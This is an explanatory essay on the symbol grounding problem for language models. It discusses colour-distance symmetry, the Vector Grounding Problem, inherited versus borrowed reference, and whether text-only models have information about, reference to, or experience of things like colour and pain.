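Matching by structure fails when a pattern is symmetrical. Suppose six colours, red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, are evenly spaced around a circle, and someone has a copy of the circle without labels. The six names can go on the six points in 720 ways. Only 12 of these keep every distance right, because the circle can turn to six positions and each has a mirror image. The distances rule out the other 708 labellings but cannot distinguish the correct one from the 11 wrong ones that remain.

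Real colours are less regular. These are the CIELAB distances between neighbours on the circle, using the standard screen version of each colour:

| Neighbours | Distance |
|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 114 |
| Yellow and green | 66 |
| Green and cyan | 105 |
| Cyan and blue | 169 |
| Blue and magenta | 58 |
| Magenta and red | 129 |

All six distances differ, so no turn or reflection fits exactly. With perfect measurements, the correct labelling is the only one that works.

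When measurements are imperfect, a wrong labelling can still fit them well. Swapping yellow with magenta and green with blue, while keeping red and cyan in place, changes the 15 distances between these colours by only 12 per cent on average. Kendall's τ between the original and swapped distances is 0.58. In the earlier test with 18 colour terms, BERT's distances matched CIELAB's much less closely than that, so they could easily fit a wrong labelling as well as the right one.

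Other facts in the text help to show which interpretation is right. Someone who swapped yellow with magenta would also have to accept magenta bananas and magenta warning signs, and every such fact is another chance to notice the mistake. Probably no swap would fit everything in a large body of text about the real world. The practical obstacle is noise, which better models can reduce.

A deeper version of the problem remains despite irregularity. If another galaxy contained an exact duplicate of the Earth, any description in terms of relations alone would fit both planets equally well, yet our word "Paris" would refer to the city on this one. The Vector Grounding Problem similarly objects that indefinitely many networks of representations could be coherent, so something besides coherence must connect a network to our world. Relations can't show which world a text is about, though once we know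 that, they can show which word goes with which item.

### Causes, history and feedback from people

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, the philosophers who wrote *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look for the extra connection in causes and history. They first separate five things that researchers call grounding:

| Kind | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about |
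| Sensorimotor | A word and representations of sights, sounds or movements |
| Relational | A word and other words |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of what they are discussing |
| Epistemic | A word and facts in a store of knowledge |

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds, including sensorimotor grounding, connect one representation to another. If a model stores an image of a dog with the word "dog", we still need to know what makes the image about dogs.

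Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to continue the recordings. The network's words would have rich links to sights and movements, but like a text-only model, it would learn only from records that people produced, with no direct contact with the world. They conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

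They draw their own requirements from theories of how brain states represent things. For example, some neurons in the visual system count as representing edges because edges cause them to fire and because evolution selected them for detecting edges. That history also explains how the neurons can be wrong, since firing when there is no edge is a failure to do what they were selected for.

A model's activations for Bergen are causally linked to the city's position, because that position influenced what people wrote and their writing influenced the activations. However, next-token training favours whatever predicts text, true or not. Developers then usually train a model further on people's ratings of its answers. If raters mark down answers that put Bergen in Denmark, this training favours activations that get its location right. Tracking locations then becomes part of what the activations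 are for, so a wrong location becomes an error about the world.

Mollo and Millière think feedback from raters allows some text-only models to meet the requirements for grounding. Their argument depends on raters rewarding correct answers, but raters may reward answers that merely sound right. Many theories also require a system to use the information its states carry. Causal interventions can test this, but there is still little evidence that models use the spatial coordinates their states encode.

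### Inherited and borrowed grounding

People can refer to things they have never encountered, such as the Andromeda galaxy or the mathematician Peano, because they belong to a community that has long used those names. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that language models may be able to refer to things in much the same way, since they learn from what that community wrote.

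In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) also start from models' dependence on human writers but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that models get around the grounding problem, rather than solving it, by using text that people have already grounded through their senses, actions and social life. When a model writes that Paris is the capital of France, readers supply the connection between the word "Paris" and the city.

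They express this in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems through the connections between their parts. A person with a question can consult what others have written or look at the world. The model's route to an answer runs only through text and has no step for looking. For a question h, an answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h).

Floridi and colleagues compare the claims a reader takes from a model's answer with those an ideally careful person could draw from reliable texts. If a model is asked what photosynthesis needs and lists only light and carbon dioxide, its answer is sound but incomplete because it leaves out water. If the model adds soil, it makes a claim that the careful person could not draw from those texts, which Floridi and colleagues call a hallucination.

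If these arguments are right, hallucinations are unavoidable, because a model without grounding cannot distinguish a true claim from a merely probable sentence. Adding cameras or a robot body to current designs would not solve the problem, since images and sensor readings are also representations.

The first prediction could distinguish their view from the others, but it does not follow from their framework. It counts a refusal to answer as sound, because the empty set is a subset of every set. A model that refused every question would therefore never hallucinate, although it would have no grounding. A more useful model could in principle refuse whenever it was likely to be wrong. Grounding also doesn't prevent such errors in people, who often misremember places they have visited.

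The second prediction is hard to test because no score would count against it. Floridi and colleagues accept that images give a model richer information and can improve its answers, but they deny that this improvement amounts to grounding.

The facts about current models therefore fit both inherited and borrowed grounding. The two views disagree about whether a speaker needs direct contact with some things before its other words can refer. People who have never seen Andromeda have seen stars, and other people can hold them responsible for what they say. Floridi and colleagues consider such experience and responsibility essential, so on their view the comparison between these people and language models fails.

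### Information, reference and experience

In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of researchers in language technology agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Some of the disagreement may come from the word "understand". People who deny that text-only models understand colour may mean that the models lack information about it, that their colour words don't refer to anything, or that they have never experienced colour. These claims are independent, as other cases show:

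| Case | Has the information? | Do the words refer? | Has the experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person blind from birth, on colour | Much of it | Yes | No |
| Someone who knows only the name "Andromeda" | Hardly any | Yes, on the community view | No |
| A colour sensor in a factory | Yes, very precise | It has no words | Presumably not |
| A text-only model, on colour | Much of it | Disputed | It has never seen any |

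Experiments can test the claim about information directly. If text contained no information about the usual colours of objects, no text-only model could name them reliably, but the largest version of PaLM was right about 81 per cent of single-colour objects. Failures are less informative, because smaller models had failed the same test and a model may hold information that a particular prompt does not bring out. The experimental evidence has weakened the octopus argument most on this claim.

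Experiments can show whether a model's states track real places and whether the model uses those states, but not whether tracking and use are enough for reference. Suppose a random process in a universe without Paris happened to produce exactly the text on which a model was trained. Training on that text could produce an identical model, which no test of the model alone could distinguish from the original. On theories that say reference depends on causal history, the new model's "Paris" would refer to nothing, while the original model's might refer to the city. Researchers therefore also need to know where a model's training data came from, and they need a theory of which origins count.

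The claim about experience is the hardest to test. A text-only model has never seen a colour, since it has received no visual input. But the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a being without any senses could still think, for example about mathematics. If he is right, a model's lack of senses does not show that it has no thoughts. His argument is no reason to believe that language models do think, or that a being without senses could know what red looks like.

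Harnad accepted in 1990 that a system able to recognise and describe everything a person can might still have no subjective experience. Decoding a model's activations does not avoid this difficulty. Researchers have found that the activations of 25 language models indicate whether a sentence describes pain, such as one about a knife cutting a finger. Barenholtz repeated the analysis with static embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector, and a pain sentence scored higher than a control sentence about 85 to 88 per cent of the time. Nobody thinks that static embeddings feel pain, so decoding descriptions of pain from a language model's activations is not evidence that the model feels it.
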